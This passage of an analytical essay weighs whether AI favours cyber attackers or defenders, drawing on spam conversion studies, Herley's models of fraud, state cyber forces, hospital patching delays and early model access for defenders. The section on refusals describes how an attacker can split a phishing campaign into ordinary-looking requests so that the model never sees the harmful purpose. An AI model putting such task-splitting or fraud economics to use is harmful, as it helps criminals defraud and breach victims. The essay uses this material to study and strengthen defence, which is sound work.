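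Respondents expected AI to handle attacks on its own sooner than defence, but the gap was modest. On a six-point scale from "AI can already do this" (1) to "never" (6), the average was 2.3 for attacking computer systems and 2.8 for defending them. The averages for phishing were lower, at 1.4 for writing phishing links and getting people to click on them and 1.7 for reliably blocking phishing messages.

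The most common reason respondents gave for expecting attackers to benefit was that attackers need only one way in. One added that defenders "prioritize reliability" and may take longer to trust AI in critical work. Another pointed out that criminals profit directly from a break-in, while a defensive measure may impose costs on another part of the same organisation. But respondents expected defenders to have more money, more lawful data and perhaps earlier access to new models. One argued that AI could automate basic precautions, such as installing known fixes, which would stop the easy attacks that make up most of the total.

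The survey is weak evidence that the asymmetry is real. The sample was small and came from the researchers' professional networks, where people may share views. Many respondents also justified their forecasts with the argument in question, so their answers mainly measure how persuasive specialists find it. A more direct test would record how long attackers and defenders each take to use a new capability, as *Cybersecurity AI* recommends.

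### Spam before language models

Attackers tolerated very high failure rates long before they had language models. *Spamalytics*, a 2008 study by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, measured the "conversion rate" of spam, the probability that an unsolicited email leads to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet that sent spam, and used it to advertise their own fake online pharmacy. According to CCIED's project page, they followed nearly half a billion messages in three campaigns, two of which imitated the spread of malicious software. They counted how many messages arrived, how many got past spam filters, and how many led to a visit and then to a "sale" or an "infection".

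According to SitePoint's *Spam ROI*, the researchers sent almost 350 million messages over 26 days in the pharmacy campaign and recorded 28 sales. That is one sale per 12.5 million messages, or about 0.000008%, so the fraudster's 0.1% threshold is high by comparison.

Such a low success rate is profitable only when attempts cost almost nothing. If a sale is worth $100 to the spammer, the campaign breaks even when sending a million messages costs $8. At one cent per message, each sale would cost $125,000. The $2 attempts in the earlier example would be far too expensive at spam's success rate. Evidence that spammers tolerate failure therefore does not apply to attacks that need expensive computing or human labour.

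SitePoint says that spammers can still make a profit, but the researchers were more cautious. *value of spam* (2008), a blog post on the findings, quotes them as saying the profit margin may be so meagre that spammers have to run their campaigns carefully. The post roughly estimates the whole operation's revenue at $3.5 million a year, but the spammers would have to share this with suppliers and cover their running costs.

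### Does early use mean greater harm?

A low threshold might lead attackers to start using AI early, even if they gain little from it. Suppose the fraudster's AI succeeds on 0.11% of attempts, just above the 0.1% threshold. A thousand attempts would bring in an average of $2,200 and cost $2,000, leaving an average profit of $200.

The harm also depends on what the fraudster would have done without AI. Suppose they previously wrote 1,000 messages a month by hand and defrauded 0.5% of the recipients, or five people. If they switch to an AI system that succeeds 0.2% of the time, they will defraud fewer people than before unless they send at least 2,500 messages a month. AI could also increase the total number of victims by attracting people who would not otherwise have committed fraud. We can't determine from the threshold alone which of these effects is largest.

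Research on phishing fits the idea that early users may gain little. A review by Guo and colleagues found that studies from 2023 to mid-2024 rated AI-generated phishing messages as less effective than human-written ones. More recent research found that automated AI phishing could match human experts. Attackers who started early may therefore have gained cheaper messages before they gained better ones. They may also have learned from their failures, a possible benefit of starting early that the formula leaves out.

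However, a group that starts using AI early may do serious damage even if it earns very little. Email providers had to handle hundreds of millions of messages that produced 28 sales, and a failed ransomware attack can still destroy a hospital's records.

An AI developer can also give defenders a head start. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

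The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting. Mosk concludes that AI helped these defenders find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. But Guo and colleagues worry that, because AI searches are partly random, attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program. Defenders could then fix many flaws without removing the ones that attackers use, which would also fit the unchanged number.

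## The case that attackers have delays of their own

Attackers may escape the delays that hold back lawful users but still face others. The fraudster in the earlier example could profit from a tool that worked once in a thousand attempts, but only because each success brought in $2,000 immediately. Real fraudsters must also find suitable victims and move the money where a bank can't recover it. An intelligence agency has to train staff and study its target. Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before they had factories that made good use of them, and attackers could be in a similar position with AI.

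Speeding up one step of an attack can save no more time than that step took. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, with 20 spent finding a way in and 80 on everything else. An AI system that finds a way in ten times as fast cuts the total to 82 days. Even if it found a way in instantly and perfectly reliably, the attack would still take 80 days.

### Turning access into money

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research divides crime for profit into three tasks: choosing a target, getting access, and turning the access into money. Most security research concentrates on getting access, but Herley argues that turning access into money is much harder than it looks.

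Stolen bank passwords are a good example. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from an American rule that limits a customer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and many banks refund everything. A bank that promises refunds cannot also let customers make irreversible transfers with only a password, because a dishonest customer could send money to a second account and then claim that a thief had done it. Banks therefore keep such transfers reversible, so a thief with a stolen password has trouble keeping the money.

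Because banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, thieves use money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have found a job. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union. The bank later reverses the first transfer and returns the $9,000 to the victim, but nobody can reverse the payment to the thief, so the mule loses $8,100.

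Mules are much scarcer than passwords. Florêncio and Herley cite an investigation of one botnet, Torpig, that found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. If each mule handles one transfer, the thieves would need almost as many mules. Sellers of stolen passwords also asked for at most 5% of the account balance, which they would hardly do if they could easily empty the accounts themselves. A gang with 10,000 passwords and ten mules gains almost nothing from using AI to steal another 90,000 passwords.

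This evidence is old and covers only American consumer accounts. Ransomware gangs that collect cryptocurrency need mules less, because the victim sends the money and cannot take it back. The same is true of fraudsters who persuade victims to make irreversible payments.

The difficulty of making money from an attack also does not hold back attackers who want something else. Herley describes hackers who broke into the journalist Matt Honan's accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he was lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account, but Herley thinks they would probably have got nothing from it. The difficulty of making money may have protected Honan's savings, but it did not stop the hackers from destroying his files.

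### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Criminals can attack millions of people only if the cost per person is tiny. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This would occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. The paper uses this cost limit to explain why most internet users escape harm each year despite poor security.

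Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, generalizes this observation into an argument about false positives, which for an attacker are people who take effort to pursue but yield nothing.

1. Only a fraction d of the population are viable targets, meaning that the attacker could actually get money out of them. The attacker cannot see in advance who they are.
2. Attacking a viable target brings a net gain G, and attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attack, C.
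3. Attacking everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, G has to be more than 99 times C. This is the adoption threshold again, for an attacker who loses nothing from a failure except the cost of the attempt.
4. If d is too low, the attacker must select likely victims from whatever is visible about them, and will make mistakes.
5. As viable targets become rarer, each one comes with more false positives. The attacker has to be more selective, and so passes over many people who would have paid.

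When viable targets are rarer, an attacker reaches a smaller share of them. In one of Herley's examples, the gain from attacking a viable target is nine times the loss from attacking a non-viable one, and the attacker can tell the two apart 90% of the time when shown one of each. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the viable targets. If one in a hundred is viable, it reaches only 34%. A tenfold fall in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of about 24. Getting better at selection requires data on past victims, which a new attacker with rare targets does not have.

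Herley uses this to explain why scammers write about fortunes trapped in West Africa, even though many people associate Nigeria with scams. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Sending the email costs almost nothing, and the time-consuming work begins when somebody answers. An absurd story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so the scammer spends time mainly on the most gullible.

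Suppose a believable email brings 1,000 replies and ten payments of $2,000, while an absurd one brings 100 replies and six payments. If each conversation costs $25 in labour, the believable email loses $5,000 and the absurd one earns $9,500.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on success rates. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails because they cannot afford anything better, while a few scammers with other stories make most of the money. That would undermine Herley's explanation of the emails, though the general argument about false positives would still hold.

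Herley also shows that an attack can be profitable on average and still ruin the attacker. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has a roughly 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim, however large the prize. After 500 failures, the attacker also can't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. A very low adoption threshold is therefore most useful to attackers with enough money to survive a long run of failures.

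AI could remove much of this constraint by making conversation cheap. If an AI system handles each reply for 50 cents, the believable email earns $19,500 and the absurd one $11,950, so the scammer now does better with the believable story, which also claims more victims. This fits Herley's model, in which an attacker whose attempts cost nothing has no reason to be selective. The saving is smaller if the AI invents information, such as passwords, because somebody has to check for these new false positives.

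### Reputation in criminal markets

A criminal who wants repeat business cannot ignore failures. A ransomware gang, for example, needs victims to believe that paying will restore their files. Suppose a ransom is $100,000 and an attack costs $1,000. If a failure costs the gang nothing beyond the attack itself, its adoption threshold is 1%. But if each failure destroys files that the gang had promised to restore, and the news costs it one future ransom, L is $100,000 and the threshold is about 50%.

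Some failures damage a ransomware gang's reputation, but an attack that never gets into a company's network does not. The gang might therefore use an unreliable AI agent to look for a way in but insist on well-tested software for locking and unlocking the files. A criminal business, like a lawful one, can require more reliability for some tasks than for others.

Criminals also sell tools and stolen data to one another. Florêncio and Herley describe markets where sellers are anonymous, cheating is common and nobody can enforce a contract. They knew of no published account of anyone seeing a completed sale, rather than just an offer. A buyer in such a market may have trouble telling a working AI tool from a fake, which could slow the spread of working ones.

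Some markets evidently work better than this. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study what leads attackers to adopt new attacks, and describes it as one where criminals trade the most prominent attack technology. Sellers with a bad reputation can also start again under a new name, which makes reputation a weak constraint, although the new name will have no record to attract customers.

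### What states need besides technology

States have money and skilled staff, but many have struggled to build effective hacking forces. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) counts more than 40 states that have publicly set up a military cyber command. In a review of Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*, which the essay summarises, Nakayama (2023) names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among the few states that actively conduct cyber operations.

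Smeets lists five requirements: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure. The people include linguists, analysts and lawyers as well as programmers. Lawyers helped plan a 2016 American operation to disrupt the Islamic State's use of the internet. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear centrifuges, relied partly on intelligence from a Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic. States also need test facilities, because it is hard to predict what a tool will encounter inside someone else's network.

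Finding new software flaws may therefore not be what holds most states back. Smeets quotes Rob Joyce, who led the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without new flaws. Known flaws also remain usable until defenders repair them, and suppliers take an average of 150 days just to produce a fix for the systems that supervise industrial equipment. An AI system that finds flaws faster would help a state, but the state would still need the lawyers and the mechanic.

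Smeets also responds to the saying that an attacker has to be right only once. He quotes Matthew Monte, who worked in American intelligence: "Attackers do not stumble into being 'right once.'" They first build infrastructure, then work through many methods that fail. This partly supports the reliability asymmetry, because skilled attackers expect to fail often. But they can tolerate those failures only after long and expensive preparation.

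These demands vary with the task. A Lawfare article on Smeets's book argues that states are already very well organised for some kinds of operation, including espionage, and may lag mainly in learning how to use hacking for military advantage. If so, a spy agency could put AI to use sooner than a new military command.

### Speed, intensity and control

Even a well-organised state has to make trade-offs. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that increasing the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation usually reduces the other two. Speed is how soon the operation has an effect after it starts. Intensity combines the severity of the damage with the number of targets. Control covers both the target system and the effects that the attacker produces through it.

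Hackers work in secret through systems that belong to somebody else, so they need time to learn how a system works before they can manipulate it. If they hurry, they are more likely to make a mistake that gives them away. In a summary for Lawfare, Maschmeyer notes that a victim who discovers an intrusion can stop it with simple measures, such as revoking passwords and removing the malware. NotPetya fits the pattern, since it had enormous reach but the attackers had very little control over where it spread.

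Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine that began in 2013, using interviews, leaked documents and forensic reports. He chose this case because Russia was a leading cyber power with a much weaker opponent and years to practise, so the constraints should have been least likely to appear, and he still found them. His evidence comes from a single conflict, however. Healey (2022) also objects that Maschmeyer's low estimate of the value of cyber operations ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that the trade-offs are unavoidable because every such operation depends on secret exploitation, and that operations become less effective as the goal becomes more urgent.

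AI could ease the trade-offs by learning a target's systems faster than people can. But an unreliable agent weakens control, and one careless action could expose an operation that took a year to prepare. That makes L very large, so a state running such an operation may want more reliability than many businesses do.

Some delays come from how an organisation chooses to work. A War on the Rocks article on US Cyber Command says operations that could contribute to a crisis within hours take weeks or months because the organisation inherited a culture of patience from the National Security Agency. It recommends changing how the force trains and letting lower-ranking officers make more decisions. There is no technical barrier to those changes, though AI cannot make them for the military.

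### How terrorist groups choose technology

The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman has long argued that terrorist groups are radical in their politics but conservative in their methods, relying mostly on guns and bombs. In a 2001 article, the policy researcher Brian Jackson used studies of how companies adopt technology to analyse how terrorist groups do so. The comparison is useful because a group that obtains a new weapon must still learn to use it, often with nowhere safe to practise.

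The adoption threshold helps explain the caution. A group with a bomb design that usually works gains little from an unfamiliar method, so B is small. A failed plot can lead the police to its members, so L is large. Both raise the threshold. The same group might readily use AI to translate propaganda, where a mistake would do it little harm.

Not all attackers have been cautious. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Past caution may also partly reflect a lack of expertise. AI could provide some of that expertise, though laboratory work has other obstacles.

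### The limited-adoption view

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe and then reject a "limited adoption" view that combines several of these points. On this view, AI agents do well in controlled experiments but are hard to use dependably against real opponents. Attacks often require stealth and discipline, so attackers would be reluctant to trust systems that are expensive and prone to failure, and AI would remain a niche tool for hackers.

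Zhuo and colleagues reply that automation tends to spread quickly once it cuts costs substantially, even when it is imperfect. Many successful techniques, such as ready-made phishing kits, were unreliable at first but still profitable at scale. AI could also change the economics of attacks without replacing human attackers, by automating part of their work, such as searching for flaws or exploring a network after a break-in. They expect the cost of running AI to keep falling, so any period of limited use is unlikely to last.

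Like the earlier argument from scale, this reply is convincing for opportunistic attacks, the kind Zhuo and colleagues have in mind. Adoption could still be limited among spies and saboteurs, who need stealth and discipline against a single target. The history of phishing kits also shows only that imperfect tools can spread, and Zhuo and colleagues do not say how long that took.

Their more important claim may be that AI can help attackers after a break-in. An agent could read a victim's documents and images, find what is most valuable, and base a demand on it. Doing this for each victim used to be too expensive, so attackers relied on general methods such as ransomware. If the forecast is right, AI will speed up the step that Herley considers the hardest.

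### Which attackers have to wait

The obstacles affect different attackers, and AI could remove some of them much more easily than others.

| Obstacle | Attackers it affects most | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Turning access into money | Thieves who must get money out of banks | It could help to recruit mules and tailor demands, but mules still need real bank accounts |
| False positives | Criminals who put labour into each victim | It could remove most of the cost if conversations become cheap |
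| Reputation | Ransomware gangs and sellers of criminal tools | Very little until the AI is dependable |
| Organisation | States that are building a military hacking force | It could do some specialists' work, but states would still need strategy and legal approval |
| Secrecy and control | Spies and saboteurs with a chosen target | It could speed up the study of a target, but its mistakes could expose the operation |
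| Preference for familiar methods | Terrorist groups | It could supply some expertise, but a failed plot would cost as much as before |

Some of these obstacles limit how much harm attackers can do but don't delay their use of AI. A shortage of money mules caps what a gang can steal with or without AI, but the gang may still start using AI on the first day it is available. Such a shortage protects people until criminals find another way to collect, as ransomware gangs did with cryptocurrency.

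Attackers have the least reason to wait when they have no secret operation or reputation to protect, and either want only to cause damage or can persuade victims to pay them directly. For them, the strong reading of the asymmetry may be nearly true. However, a state that wants to shut down a particular power grid at a chosen moment may have to prepare for months or years, and better AI would shorten only part of that work.

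## The case that defences matter more than adoption speed

A good defence can stop even attackers who have no reason to delay using AI. A fraudster may use a new AI model on the day it comes out and earn nothing, because email filters catch the messages. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of misuse on defences of this kind. They accept that attackers can move quickly, and want governments and firms to make attacks fail more often and do less damage.

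### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that the economic evidence so far fits the view of AI as a normal technology. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed easy to automate. He then asks what happens if the view is wrong. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", whereas many technologists expect AI to start building better versions of itself and to gain dangerous abilities at unprecedented speed.

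In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe Thompson as far more pessimistic about AI's risks than about its effect on jobs. They report that he considers AI abnormal because new abilities can emerge that even its developers did not foresee, so earlier technologies are a poor guide to its dangers. On his view, governments might be justified in stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor add that Thompson leaves the details of such restrictions vague.

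They answer that slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs, while their argument about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance and resilience. They write that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The reliability asymmetry therefore doesn't undermine their position on misuse, though it does count against reading their account of slow diffusion as a promise of safety. To refute their position on misuse, a critic has to show that defences are too weak or will arrive too late.

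Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why they would rather not rely on restricting AI companies. They count a government measure as more extraordinary if it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, if it burdens people other than those who cause the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures can work when a technology has a physical bottleneck, as nuclear weapons do with enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think hostile states can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), then paid access to closed ones, and tighten the rules as training became cheaper.

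Thompson's worry about unforeseen abilities applies to some defences but not others. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from ransomware regardless of who or what wrote it. But nobody can fix a software flaw until someone has found it, so a sudden jump in the ability to find flaws can catch defenders unprepared.

### Defences outside the model

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that refusals cannot be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. An attacker planning a phishing campaign might use AI to scan social media, pick out employees who have revealed personal details, and write each one a persuasive email. Each task is ordinary on its own. The request to draft an email doesn't show whether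 it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker's software connects the steps.

A stricter model would also block honest marketers, and giving it access to users' private data so it could judge their intentions would create new security risks. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that refusals deter casual attackers. The argument is weaker for requests with an obviously harmful purpose, such as one for a program that encrypts a stranger's files, which few legitimate users would need.

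They prefer defences downstream of the model, at the point where an attack reaches its victim. Against phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings about malicious websites, operating systems that limit what an intruder can do, and staff training. All of these were developed against human attackers, and they work regardless of who wrote the email.

Downstream defences can be effective without being very reliable. The fraudster in the earlier example earned $2,000 from each success, paid $2 per attempt and needed to succeed once in a thousand attempts to break even. If the AI would succeed 1% of the time against unprotected victims, a filter that stops 95% of the messages cuts the success rate to 0.05%. A thousand attempts then cost $2,000 and bring in an average of $1,000, so the fraud loses money. The same filter would be a poor defence against a spy who needs only one password,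 because one message in twenty still gets through. The protection against fraud lasts only while attempts stay expensive. If the cost falls to 50 cents per attempt, the fraudster makes a profit again despite the filter.

Resilience covers what happens when such defences fail, though most of the work has to be done beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who contrast it with risk analysis, precaution and legal liability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. The last recommendation shows that the speed of adoption still matters to their position, since many defences require organisations to change and attacks may not.

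### The fuzzing precedent

Software developers have already seen one large jump in the ability to find flaws. A fuzzer feeds enormous numbers of odd inputs to a program to see what makes it crash. Symbolic execution tools work out which inputs would lead a program into each of its branches. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years and that anyone, including criminals, can download them. The tools nonetheless became central to defence. Defenders paid for much of their development and had deeper access to the software being tested. Google has since added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software.

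In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it plausible that government action would have reduced the damage. They think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a 2019 result by Garfinkel and Dafoe that gives a theoretical reason to expect conditions to get worse for defenders before they improve. When attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase favours attackers if investment is low and defenders once it is high.

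In a simplified case, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find a share q of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × q × (1 − q). If both sides find 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 9 to use. If both find 50%, it has 25, and if both find 90%, it has 9 again. Giving both sides better tools therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Real software is more complicated, because developers keep adding new flaws and a single serious one may be enough for an attacker.

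The calculation also assumes that finding a flaw removes it. A hospital that hasn't installed any of the fixes gets no benefit from the defender's search. When both sides find 90%, the attacker can use all 90 flaws against the hospital, plus any others that the defender has made public. The precedent of fuzzers is limited in the same way, because they helped software companies but didn't install fixes on customers' machines.

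### Contests between AI attackers and defenders

Experiments in which AI agents attack and defend under equal conditions give the optimists some support. *Cybersecurity AI* tested agents in 23 contests where each team had to break into its opponent's systems while protecting its own. Defending agents repaired a flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attacking agents broke in in 28.3%.

The defenders led only under a loose definition of success. Their success rate fell to 23.9% when the repaired system also had to keep working, and to 15.2% when success required that no intruder got in at all. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, though with only 23 contests a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

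The fall from 54.3% to 23.9% illustrates the reliability asymmetry within the contest. More than half of the successful repairs did not count once the defender had to keep the system running, which the attacker did not have to do. The defenders still had an easier job than a hospital's technical staff, because they could change a system immediately, without waiting for a supplier's release, a safety test or a quiet night on the ward.

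### Fixes that nobody has installed

Some of the most expensive attacks on record used flaws that already had a fix. Murphy and Stone describe WannaCry, a 2017 attack that spread by itself across hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released the fix about two months earlier. Victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, so the attackers gained little compared with the damage they caused.

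The credit-reporting company Equifax had an even clearer warning that year. On 6 March, the Apache project announced a flaw in Struts, a component that Equifax used to build web applications, and the US Department of Homeland Security alerted the company. Staff finished installing the fix within days, but they missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and copied records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. It had relied on its employees to know which software ran where. An audit years earlier had recommended a full inventory and automatic patching, but the company had done neither.

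Hospitals are the standard example of slow repair. Hospital systems take an average of 471 days to install a fix, according to Guo and colleagues, who cite 2024 slides by Andrew Carney on UPGRADE, ARPA-H's programme to automate hospital security. ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, says only that health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale, while suppliers of consumer products need days or weeks, on its *UPGRADE* page. According to CyberScoop, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, told a hacker conference that the average in health care can be 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries. ARPA-H is part of that department, so the 471 and 491 figures may well come from the same research.

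Data from security testing show faster repairs, but only for the flaws that get fixed. Cobalt, a company that sells simulated attacks, found that its health care customers took a median of 58 days to resolve a serious flaw. But they resolved only 57.4% of all serious flaws, and took about eight months to resolve half. Cobalt's customers have also paid for a test, which suggests that they care more about security than most, and a flaw in a hospital's website is easier to repair than one in an infusion pump. A figure of well over a year is believable for medical equipment, but it is a poor estimate for a hospital's systems as a whole.

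Part of the delay in patching occurs outside the hospital. An RSA Conference article follows fixes for two components found in critical infrastructure. In one case, 76 days passed between the publication of the corrected code and the project's release of a version that suppliers could use. In the other, the project never produced such a release. After a release, the supplier of the finished product must still build and test its own update, and the customer has to schedule the installation, sometimes with a visit from an engineer. Most hospitals and utilities cannot shorten this process because they cannot rebuild products they have bought. Neither flaw was reported to have been exploited.

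Many organisations give themselves 30 days to patch a security flaw, but attackers often need much less time to exploit one. Weiss (2026), in *Healthcare's 30-day patch policy may already be obsolete*, cites the security company Rapid7's finding that in 2025 a median of five days passed between the publication of a serious flaw and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws under attack. This figure covers only flaws that reached the list, so attackers may not exploit a typical flaw that quickly, but a 30-day deadline is too slow for many of the flaws they do exploit.

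### Organisations at the trailing edge

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate about attack and defence concerns a small group of companies. Google can afford to search its own software with AI and act on what it finds. The organisations they call "trailing-edge" run old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. They cite a British government survey which found that 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year. The 32% figure probably overstates the problem, since a small firm without a policy may have laptops that update themselves.

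Such firms have mostly avoided the consequences. Murphy and Stone think this is because skilled criminals were scarce and had more rewarding targets than obscure companies. If AI takes over much of the labour, more criminals can attack more firms, and obscurity will no longer protect them. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to turn the public description of a flaw into working attack code much faster, so they think a firm that catches up with today's best practice may still respond too slowly.

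This is a forecast, and it assumes that criminals can get capable models that will carry out their requests. It also doesn't rebut most of Cormac Herley's argument about crime. A gang that can break into ten times as many small firms still needs a way to turn access into money, and some of those firms will have nothing worth stealing. But an attacker who wants only to cause damage, or a ransomware gang that can collect from small victims cheaply, would benefit as Murphy and Stone expect.

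### When slow patching makes sense

The adoption threshold applies to defences as well as to attacks. A new fix may conflict with other software, and O'Neill points out that hospitals cannot simply shut down and reboot. Suppose a hospital could let an AI system install fixes without human testing. Going without a fix carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million break-in, so a successful installation is worth $1,000. A bad one disrupts a ward and costs $50,000. If the running cost is negligible, the system has to be right at least 50,000/51,000 of the time, or about 98%, to break even. A manager might reasonably keep the human testers and accept the delay.

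If AI makes the break-in ten times as likely, a successful installation is worth $10,000 and the threshold falls to about 83%. The hospital should then accept a less reliable system, because waiting has become more dangerous. More generally, a rise in attacks should lead defenders to accept less reliable AI and adopt it sooner. But they may not learn of the rise in time. Murphy and Stone report that firms tend to increase their security spending after a successful attack on them, which is too late to protect the first victims.

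The hospital's calculation also leaves out losses that fall on other people. When a company leaks its customers' data, the customers bear part of the harm and can rarely get compensation from the company. The company therefore gains less from a quick fix than society does, and will demand more reliability from an automatic system than society would want. Rules can correct for this by setting deadlines for fixing flaws. The security firm Clearwater describes a US directive, BOD 26-04, that sorts flaws by whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. The most urgent flaws must be fixed within three days, while low-risk ones can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, not private hospitals.

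Choosing what to fix first matters more as the number of fixes grows. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a record. A hospital that could test a hundred fixes a month would need half a year to test July's if all of them affected its systems.

### How much a head start is worth

Defenders can also gain time if developers give them a powerful model before releasing it to the public. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability, when society can prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor support modest versions of this approach, such as voluntary testing before release, because they could give defenders more time. But they think this buffer is short, and estimate that publicly available models are at most a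 few months behind the best ones.

A head start of a few months is long enough for some defenders but far too short for others. If the head start is 120 days and the supplier has a fix ready on the first day, an organisation that installs the fix within 60 to 90 days is protected at least a month before attackers get the same capability. A hospital that takes 471 days remains exposed for 351 days after attackers get it.

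AI can speed up the supplier's part. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA reports that the teams found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, though its results page gives the share found as 86%, which would imply a total of about 63 rather than 70. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about and repaired 11 of them. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and the results page lists the average cost of a task as about $152.

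Defenders, like attackers, gain only a limited amount from speeding up a single step. If a supplier cuts the time it takes to write a fix from 30 days to 45 minutes, the time until a slow hospital is safe falls from 501 days to 471. Guo and colleagues found no research in 2025 on using AI to install fixes rather than write them. They expect AI eventually to help with installation by writing tests and resolving conflicts between programs. UPGRADE aims to build simulated copies of hospital equipment on which suppliers and hospitals could test fixes safely.

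Publishing a fix also shortens defenders' head start. Attackers can study the fix, and an ordinary model may be enough to exploit a flaw that only the best model could have found. If they take five days to do this, the slow hospital is exposed for 466 days, and the 120-day delay before attackers get the best model does not help it with that flaw. The hospital isn't necessarily worse off, because attackers might later have found the flaw themselves before any fix existed. But early access mainly benefits organisations that install fixes quickly.

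Mosk's results from Project Glasswing are encouraging on this point. The firms with early access disclosed many more flaws, but the number that attackers exploited within a month did not rise. It should have risen if publishing more fixes had quickly helped attackers. But a month is too short to show what happens to organisations that need a year or more to install the fixes.

Early access also requires deciding who counts as a defender. Guo and colleagues favour giving established defenders better access than attackers, but admit that "established" is hard to define. A large software supplier is an easy choice, while a rural hospital needs help more but may have nobody who could use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing important but insufficient for this reason. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, utilities and small businesses, and rewards for outside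 experts who find flaws in these organisations' systems.

### Who has to adopt a defence

Diffusion lag matters less to a defence when fewer people must act before it works. An email provider can improve its spam filter once and protect every customer the same day, including those who have never heard of phishing. Murphy and Stone note that Apple's and Google's spending on security partly reaches the people who use their devices and services. A firm that runs its own old software on its own machines gets much less of this protection. Moving to a well-run cloud service might improve the firm's security more than an AI tool would, but the move is the kind of slow organisational change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in their account of electrification.

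Governments face similar delays. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these well. They think this is one reason restrictions on AI companies look attractive, since a president can impose some of them alone. They still prefer resilience, partly because a single discovery that made models much cheaper to train could undo the restrictions and expose an unprepared society. Restrictions are a weak long-term defence because they gain only a few months, which is also all the time a slow hospital would have to prepare.

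## When repeated attempts make up for unreliability

The reliability asymmetry depends on failures doing the attacker little harm and on the next attempt having a real chance of working. But a failure can alert the defender, and a target that resists the first attempt may also resist many more.

### Independent attempts

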